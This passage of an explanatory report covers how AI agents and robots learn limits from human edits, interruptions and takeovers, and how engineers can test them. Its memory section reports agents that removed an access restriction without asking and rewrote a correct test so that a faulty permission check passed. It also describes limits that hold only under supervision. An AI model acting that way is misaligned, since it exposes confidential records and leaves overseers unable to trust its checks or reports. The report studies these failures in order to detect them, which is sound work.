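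Three people also edited summaries by CIPHER and by an agent that knew the true preference. They left 60 per cent of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77 per cent of the other agent's. But the researchers had told them which preference to enforce, so the edits didn't reflect their own preferences. Also, none of the preferences in the study was a prohibition. The results are encouraging for learning a user's style, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent can learn to keep door codes private.

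### Training on edits

Engineers can also fine-tune a model on edits, training it further so that the lesson becomes part of the network. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analyse three ways to do this. The model can learn to reproduce the edited version. It can learn to prefer the edited version to its own draft, through training that raises the probability of the edit and lowers that of the draft. Or a second model can learn to predict how much editing a draft will need, and reinforcement learning can then train the first model to write drafts that are predicted to need little. Misra and colleagues tested the first two methods.

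Whether copying the edited responses or learning preferences from the edits works better depends partly on how thoroughly people edit. Let γ be the smallest probability, across all drafts, that the user's edit produces the ideal response. Under the assumptions in the paper, editing reduces the distance between the model's responses and the ideal ones by at least a fraction γ. If γ is 0.25, up to three quarters of the distance may remain, and a model that copies the edited responses also copies their remaining faults. The bound for learning preferences doesn't depend on γ, but it requires edits that cover the relevant kinds of response.

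Misra and colleagues used the same tasks as Gao and colleagues, with a language model as the user. A thorough user corrected every fault in a draft, and a partial user corrected a random selection. All the trained models then faced the thorough user. The table gives the average edit distance as a share of the draft's length:

| Training | Summaries, thorough user | Summaries, partial user | Emails, thorough user | Emails, partial user |
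|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copy the edited version | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edited version | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switch between the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, copying a partial user's summaries hardly helped. Preference training did better with a partial user's edits, but with a thorough user's edits it made the summaries worse than no training did. Models trained on preferences also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to trim the output. Switching between models had the smallest worst-case shortfall, but its lead over training on both signals at once was negligible.

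A person who edits only part of a draft may leave in forbidden content as well as poor style. Suppose the draft email contains both the door code and the alarm code, and the manager notices and removes only the door code. A model that learns to copy the edited email learns to send alarm codes. Comparing the two versions avoids this because the alarm code appears in both, but it doesn't teach the model that sending the alarm code is forbidden.

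Users could help by marking what was wrong. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlight the parts of a response that they like or dislike and say why. The model rewrites the disliked parts one at a time and is trained on comparisons between each version and the next. This worked better than comparing whole responses or complete rewrites. But highlighting was the annotators' job, and a manager in a hurry may not do it.

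### Learning from the next message

In a chat, the user's next message often contains the correction. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled 109 real conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later messages. Most of it was negative, ranging from a plain statement that the answer was wrong to a rephrased request.

A language model used to find this feedback identified only 36 per cent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 per cent of those it flagged contained none. Some users also praised a model for complying with a harmful request that it should have refused, so rewarding every praised answer could teach the agent to cross a limit.

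To test whether the content of complaints was useful, the researchers had a stronger model rewrite the answers that users had complained about. In one version the model was given the complaint, and in the other it answered the original question from scratch. They trained two smaller models on the new answers. With one of the two collections of conversations, including the complaint raised both models' scores on a test of short questions but lowered them on a test of longer, more realistic ones, in one case from 52 to 32. Liu and colleagues suggest that models trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. Simply promoting praised answers and suppressing criticised ones gave mixed results and made one model worse on the realistic test.

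*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) deals with one source of this noise. It trains a model on its own responses using the user's next message, and the training signal is close to zero when that message is unrelated to the response. This would stop a change of subject from counting as a complaint, though it wouldn't help with a message that is relevant but ambiguous, such as "take the code out".

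### How often people interrupt

Most published methods use simulated users, so records of people at work are valuable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default the agent asks for permission before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work between the user's messages).

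Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every action and instead watch for trouble. The company acknowledges that these users may also give the agent harder tasks, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each action. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been unusual from the start.

Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. Others had enough help to continue alone (7 per cent), wanted to do the next step themselves (7 per cent) or had changed their requirements (5 per cent). An engineer who labelled every interrupted action as forbidden would probably be wrong most of the time. Claude assigned the reasons, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking them against the conversations.

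*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* provides a smaller but more detailed record. Twenty people each completed 20 tasks with an agent that worked in their web browser, and the dataset, CowCorpus, records whether the person or the agent took each step. People intervened when the agent made a mistake or kept repeating steps without making progress, and when they noticed a preference they hadn't stated. Someone who had asked for toothpaste might only mention the brand after seeing the agent choose another one. Some stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, because an earlier attempt had failed and they feared a mistake they couldn't undo.

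The researchers sorted the participants into four groups:

- **Hands-off** users hardly ever intervened.
- **Takeover** users intervened rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves.
- **Hands-on** users intervened often and regularly passed control back and forth.
- **Collaborative** users made short, selective interventions, usually earlier, and returned control to the agent.

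The researchers chose to use four types, and 20 people are too few to show that these types exist more widely. But the differences matter for anyone who pools logs. If a user lets an agent email a door code, that is almost no evidence about whether sharing door codes is allowed when the user is hands-off, but at least weak evidence of approval when the user is hands-on.

The researchers also trained models to predict interventions. They report that training improved accuracy by 61 to 63 per cent, but these figures are percentage points, and the untrained models used for comparison did very badly. The best trained model was right on 85.3 per cent of steps, the same as a rule that never predicts an intervention. In the test, it predicted 16 interventions, 8 of them correctly, and missed 29 of the 37 that occurred. An agent that used such predictions to decide when to ask for help received ratings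 36.8 per cent higher than the original agent. This is weak evidence that the predictions caused the improvement, because only 16 people rated the new agent and 12 of them had never used the original.

### What a missing interruption means

The rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 per cent of turns in Claude Code could mean that uninterrupted turns are either more or less likely to contain a serious mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of turns contain a serious mistake and that people interrupt only for serious mistakes. A beginner who interrupts 5 per cent of turns misses half the mistakes, so about 5 per cent of the uninterrupted turns are bad. An expert who interrupts 9 per cent misses a tenth of them, which leaves about 1 per cent bad. But if the expert sets harder tasks, and 18 per cent of turns contain a serious mistake, the expert also misses half, and about 10 per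 cent of the uninterrupted turns are bad. An engineer who knows only the interruption rate can't tell these cases apart.

A falling intervention rate is equally ambiguous. Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent had probably improved, but staff who had stopped paying attention would also have intervened less.

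Even explicit approval can be very weak evidence that a user considers an action acceptable. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the figures in support of a product that replaces these requests.

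These figures still allow a rough calculation. If people approve 97 per cent of harmless commands and 86.4 per cent of dangerous ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by 0.864/0.97, or about 0.89. A 10 per cent probability of danger therefore falls only to 9 per cent, or to 9.8 per cent after 50 requests. An engineer would do better to learn from decisions about plans, which people seem to read.

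### Where to keep a correction

Once the manager has explained that clients must not have the door code, the agent has to keep that information somewhere. There are three main options:

| Place | How far one correction spreads | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | To the rest of the conversation, if the agent still has it | Say so, or start a new conversation |
| A written memory or rule file | To every later task for which the agent loads it | Edit or delete the entry, and any copies |
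| The model's weights | Potentially to every task, and to everyone who uses the model | Restore an earlier version or train again |

Keeping a correction in the conversation is the safest choice if it applies only to today's email. But an agent on a long task often condenses its history, and the correction may disappear. *AMBER* (2026) measured a similar loss in web agents that repeatedly overwrite their notes. Two steps after an action failed, the error message was still in the notes in 25.6 per cent of runs, and after five steps in 0.8 per cent. These agents repeated the invalid action an average of 1.95 times, compared with 1.29 for an agent that only added to its notes. The messages came from websites, but a user's objection could presumably disappear in the same way.

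Written memories last longer, and agents can apply them far too widely. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent saved a note after harmlessly deleting a scratch file. In all ten runs, the note later led it to remove a step that restricted access to stored files, without asking, which let every reader on the account open confidential safeguarding records. Another agent repaired ten out-of-date software tests and saved a note about fixing the test instead of the code. When a correct test later exposed a faulty permission check, the agent rewrote the test to allow an unknown user role to delete things. Without the note, it left the test alone and reported the fault. These are selected examples, and the notes came from ordinary requests rather than corrections, but agents could apply a note about a correction too widely in the same way.

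*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes agents that apply one user's preference to other people or to a shared decision. In the office example, the agent might apply the manager's preference for short emails to messages it writes for a colleague. *MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system for agents, is meant to limit this spread by keeping corrections that concern only the current task out of long-term storage. The system must first identify those corrections, which is the same problem as interpreting the deleted sentence.

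People also store permissions, which can allow more than they intend. Anthropic reports that almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written a rule that lets the agent run some commands without asking. Most of these rules cover an entire programming language, such as Python, and in practice allow almost anything, so someone who approved one harmless script may also have given the agent permission to delete their files.

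A user can read and change a written memory, but removing a lesson may take more than one request. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied claims that two personal agents had accepted from their users and saved. Without any correction, the agents failed 35.3 and 36.5 per cent of later tasks. Two messages asking them to edit their notes reduced this to about 30 and 31 per cent, and worked better than taking the claim back in conversation. About three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes afterwards, so a user has to check the file to know whether a lesson is gone. A strong instruction given before the agent saved anything worked about as well as the two later messages.

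CIPHER reuses its descriptions, so a mistaken one from the twelfth email may reappear in the records of the fifteenth and the twentieth. Deleting the original leaves those copies in place, which makes the mistake harder to remove.

Corrections trained into a model's weights don't depend on the agent finding the right note, so they suit lessons that many users have taught independently. They are also the hardest to inspect, since nobody can read in the weights what the model learned from a user deleting a sentence. Undoing a correction by restoring an earlier version of the model also removes everything else it has learned since. Gao and colleagues add that training a separate model for each user is expensive, and that fine-tuning may invalidate the safety tests a model passed before release.

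A single deletion is too little evidence to justify changing the weights. A rule file is a better place for the door code correction, provided the entry states its scope and reason: "Do not send door or alarm codes to anyone outside the company, because former clients could use them to get in." The scope keeps the agent from withholding the code from new staff, and the reason helps it recognise that sending a photograph of the keypad instructions is just as bad. The manager can also set the mail program to block any outgoing message that contains the code, which works even if the agent ignores the file.

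## Checking that the agent has learned the limit

An agent has to respect a limit, such as a rule about door codes or a ban on using the stairs, even when no one is supervising it. The usual evidence that it will is a falling intervention rate. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, defines this rate as the share of time steps on which an intervention is active, averaged over all runs.

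The definition affects which robot looks better. Suppose two robots each make ten runs of 100 steps. A supervisor takes over from the first robot once, for 50 steps, and refuses five single actions by the second. Measured as a share of steps, the rates are 5 per cent and 0.5 per cent, although the supervisor objected to the second robot five times as often. If a machine decides when to call for help, the rate also depends heavily on its threshold, so the survey recommends reporting the rate and the threshold together.

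### Four reasons for a falling rate

Suppose the delivery robot sets out on 1,000 deliveries in January and passes the stairwell on 200 of them. Its supervisor intervenes 40 times, always near the stairs. In June the supervisor intervenes only 10 times in 1,000 deliveries, so the rate per delivery has fallen from 4 to 1 per cent. There are at least four possible reasons:

| Reason | Observation that would reveal it |
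|---|---|
| The robot improved | It still passes the stairwell 200 times and delivers as many parcels, and a reviewer finds fewer bad passes than in January |
| It avoids the task | It passes the stairwell only 50 times, so the rate per pass is still 20 per cent, and more parcels go undelivered |
| The supervisor relaxed | A reviewer who watches January and June recordings in random order, without dates, objects to both equally often |
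| Conditions got easier | January's policy, run in a simulation of June's corridor, also needs only about 10 interventions |

These causes can occur together. For software agents, human involvement also varies with the difficulty of the work. On its public API, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67 per cent on complex ones. A customer who moved to harder work might therefore intervene less even if the agent had not changed.

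It also helps to measure the agent's performance without its supervisor. In tests of Sirius, the person and the robot together completed every task, so their joint success could not show whether the policy was improving. Liu and colleagues therefore measured how often the policy succeeded on its own and reported the share of human control separately.

Regulators have had the same problem with self-driving cars. Companies testing them in California used to report how often automated driving ended. Axios' *The fuzzy numbers for tracking AV progress* (2018) called the number of takeovers a poor indicator of performance without details of their context. The state changed its rules on April 28, 2026, according to the California State Assembly (2026). The old reports included routine and precautionary takeovers, according to California DMV's *Final statement of reasons*. The new reports cover takeovers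 in which a driver responds to a relevant system failure. Companies must also report hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

This is probably a better way to monitor companies. But an engineer trying to learn a limit should keep the precautionary takeovers, because a robot can head for the stairs even when all its systems are working normally.

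### Testing both sides of the edge

Before training, the engineer should set aside some of the corrections for testing, perhaps one day's log in five. Whole days are better than single steps, because neighbouring steps are so alike that a policy trained on one is barely tested by the next. The test should also include the runs from those days in which no one intervened, since a limit that forbids everything would predict every correction.

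The engineer can then check whether the learned limit predicts the held-back corrections better than a trivial rule. In the *MILE* user study, for example, a rule that always predicted no intervention would have been right 60 to 70 per cent of the time. The corrections should come from people, because a simulated supervisor may intervene at different times from a person.

Corrections held back for testing have the same bias as the ones used for training. If the supervisor always stops the robot a metre early, a learned limit that is a metre too strict will predict those stops perfectly. The engineer therefore also needs test situations based on independent evidence of the true limit, such as a braking test or a building rule.

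Suppose this evidence puts the edge two metres from the top step. The engineer asks the robot to leave a parcel 2.2 metres from the step, then to leave the same parcel 1.8 metres away, with the same speed, load and lighting. The robot passes the pair only if it makes the first delivery and refuses the second. A robot that always refuses or always accepts fails every pair, and one that decides by tossing a coin passes a quarter of them on average.

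The pairs should cover different speeds and staircases, and parts of the edge where nobody has corrected the robot. Xie and colleagues' drone, for example, would have needed pairs at the bottom of the gate. If the robot fails at a gap of 40 centimetres, the engineer can widen the gap until it passes, to measure how precisely it has learned the limit.

The engineer should report the two kinds of error separately. These two robots have the same overall accuracy in 100 invented pairs:

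| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| False permissions | 2 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
| False prohibitions | 18 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Correct decisions overall | 90% | 90% |

Robot A will annoy people waiting for parcels, but Robot B is much more likely to fall down the stairs. Overall accuracy is even less informative on ordinary deliveries, because if only one situation in 100 is forbidden, a robot that has learned no limit makes the right decision 99 per cent of the time.

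A second supervisor should then judge the same situations without seeing the first one's answers. Their overall rate of agreement can be misleading, because two people who each object to a random 10 per cent of situations will agree 82 per cent of the time. The situations they disagree on are more useful to look at. If most of these are between 1.5 and 2.5 metres from the step, no robot can satisfy both people there, and the engineer has to settle the disagreement before grading the robot on those situations.

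The last test is to let the robot run with nobody ready to step in, either in simulation or on a flat floor with tape marking the stairs. This test is needed because an intervention in a supervised run hides what the robot would have done next. The robot may also have learned to rely on the supervisor to step in, or to behave well only when a supervisor is connected. To check for this, the engineer can repeat the pairs with the supervisor's controller switched on and off and compare the false permissions. The engineer can test an email agent the same way, using a copy of the mailbox that contains fake door codes and can't send anything.

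### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose the robot makes no false permissions in n trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Thirty trials without a failure support a claim of "below 10 per cent", 300 support "below 1 per cent", and 3,000 support "below 0.1 per cent". A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so 300 trials then support only "below 1.6 per cent". To claim "below 1 per cent", the engineer needs about 475 trials with no more than one failure.

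Only trials in forbidden situations count towards the bound on false permissions, so 300 pairs provide 300 such trials, not 600. The trials also have to be independent. Replaying one approach to the stairs 300 times with a policy that always makes the same choice counts as one trial. The engineer also can't keep training new versions until one has no failures. If five versions each fail 1 per cent of the time, there is a 22 per cent chance that at least one gets through 300 trials without a failure.

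This bound requires only trials, not the recorded failures that Feldman and colleagues' conformal guarantee needs. However, the bound applies only to the situations tested, so 300 clean trials on one staircase are little evidence about another.

### Replaying a takeover without the supervisor

Some corrections were unnecessary, and the engineer would like to find them before using them to draw or test a limit. One way is to simulate what would have happened if the supervisor had done nothing. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, did this on a large scale. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel, plus 65,000 miles without one up to September 2020.

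For each takeover, Waymo used the following procedure:

1. The simulation starts with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, together with its sensor recordings. The self-driving software then continues the drive.
2. The simulation checks whether the car's new path overlaps with the recorded path of anyone else on the road.
3. If it does, a model of human behaviour replaces the other person's recorded path with the braking or swerving that person might have done in response.
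4. If the two still touch, analysts estimate the severity of the collision.

The third step prevents some false alarms. Suppose the car begins to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and speeds up again. The driver behind never needed to brake, so replaying that driver's recorded path would show a collision with the slower simulated car, even though a real driver would probably have braked.

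Waymo replayed each takeover with the software the car was running at the time. Schwall and colleagues explain that newer software could have given misleading results, because it had benefited from the lessons of those same takeovers. This is also the reason for holding back corrections from training.

They first counted 20 actual contacts and 27 simulated ones. In two of the actual contacts the operator had already taken over, and the simulation showed that the outcome would have been worse without the takeover. They moved these two to the simulated column, which gives the published totals:

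| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, typically at a junction | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist struck the car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

If Waymo had counted only actual contacts, it would have found one angled collision instead of 15. Operators could prevent many angled collisions by taking over, but they could do little about a car hitting theirs from behind. Their interventions therefore changed both the number and type of failures recorded. In nearly all the contacts, another road user had broken a rule or made another error.

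More than 99.9 per cent of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Since 29 did, there must have been more than 29,000 takeovers, or at least one every 210 miles. Waymo counted every exit from automated driving, including routine ones. An engineer who labelled the driving before every takeover as forbidden would have created a huge number of false prohibitions.

But the lack of an accident doesn't prove that a takeover was unnecessary. Without the takeover, a delivery robot might have passed five centimetres from the top step and not fallen, but it would still have entered the forbidden region. So the replay should check both whether the robot has an accident and whether it crosses the region's independently measured edge.

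The result of the replay also depends on how it models other people. Waymo's model gave a single response to each situation, although real drivers differ in how quickly they react. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and that a distracted driver might have caused others that the simulation missed. They suggest estimating probabilities instead. For the delivery robot, an engineer could replay a stop 100 times with different reactions from a passer-by. If the robot enters the forbidden region in 30 of them, the label should record a 30% chance of entering it.

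*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that neither simulation nor actual driving is enough on its own to decide whether a car is ready. Waymo also used closed-course tests to check the assumptions in its simulations.

A developer can use replays to excuse its own system. Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, reports the share of miles that did not require on-site support. According to its *4Q24 Shareholder Letter*, this includes miles on which a vehicle received support but Aurora later concluded, using analysis that included simulation, that the support had not been required. This may reasonably correct for cautious operators, but Aurora benefits whenever it decides that help was unnecessary. Publishing the figure with and without the excused miles would let outsiders see how much these decisions change it.

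### What Waymo's later record adds

The 2020 data included no crashes, actual or simulated, in the two most severe categories. By the 3/n rule, 6.1 million miles without such a crash are still consistent with a rate as high as about 0.5 per million miles. Schwall and colleagues say the distance was too short to draw meaningful conclusions about these crashes.

Waymo has since driven much further without anyone behind the wheel, so nobody has to simulate what would have happened without an operator. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early comparison over 7.1 million miles that found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. By June 2026 the total was 271.3 million miles, and Waymo reported 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar roads.

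The figures also bear on how the cars manage at intersections without an operator, a question the 2020 study left open. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 it would have expected from human drivers. The improvement was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 reported and 169 expected. *Waymo simulated driving behavior* found a similar weakness when it replayed reconstructed crashes with Waymo's software in place of the driver who had to respond. In 8 per cent of the simulations, the outcome was much the same as in the original crash, and in all of these another vehicle hit the car from behind.

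Independent researchers also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. But Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4 per cent higher than human drivers'.

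The 3/n rule is useful for interpreting results from single cities. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta over 8.6 million miles, which its table lists as a 100 per cent reduction. The rule gives an upper bound of about 0.35 such crashes per million miles, which is higher than Waymo's estimate of 0.22 for human drivers there. A car exactly as safe as those drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of the same record.

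This is strong evidence that the cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on these roads. But it can't show how much the cars learned from operators' takeovers, because Waymo also improved its software in other ways.

### Recognising common failures

The tests can help an engineer find out what the agent has learned instead of the intended limit:

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The forbidden region is too wide | Many false prohibitions, long detours and undelivered parcels. Pronovost and colleagues' lander, which never landed, is an extreme case |
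| The limit follows one supervisor's habits | It predicts that person's held-back corrections well and a second supervisor's badly, or it is stricter at the hours when the first one worked |
| The rule depends on an accidental feature | The robot's behaviour changes when the engineer removes an object that has nothing to do with the danger |
| Part of the edge is missing | False permissions cluster at speeds or places with no corrections |
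| The limit holds only under supervision | False permissions rise when the engineer disconnects the supervisor's controls |

An accidental feature can be hard to notice. Suppose a red fire extinguisher hangs beside the top step, and every correction happened near that staircase. The robot could pass every pair there by keeping two metres from the extinguisher. The engineer therefore has to vary the stairs and the extinguisher separately, with 100 invented trials of each combination:

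| | Extinguisher present | Extinguisher absent |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs ahead | Stops in 98 | Stops in 15 |
| No stairs ahead | Stops in 90 | Stops in 3 |

The robot has mostly learned to avoid fire extinguishers, so it will stop needlessly in safe corridors that have one and may drive down a staircase that doesn't.

The email agent could make a similar mistake if the door code was the only four-digit number that the manager deleted. To test for this, the engineer can ask the agent to send a client a four-digit order number, which it should do, and then to send the door code spelled out in words, which it should refuse.
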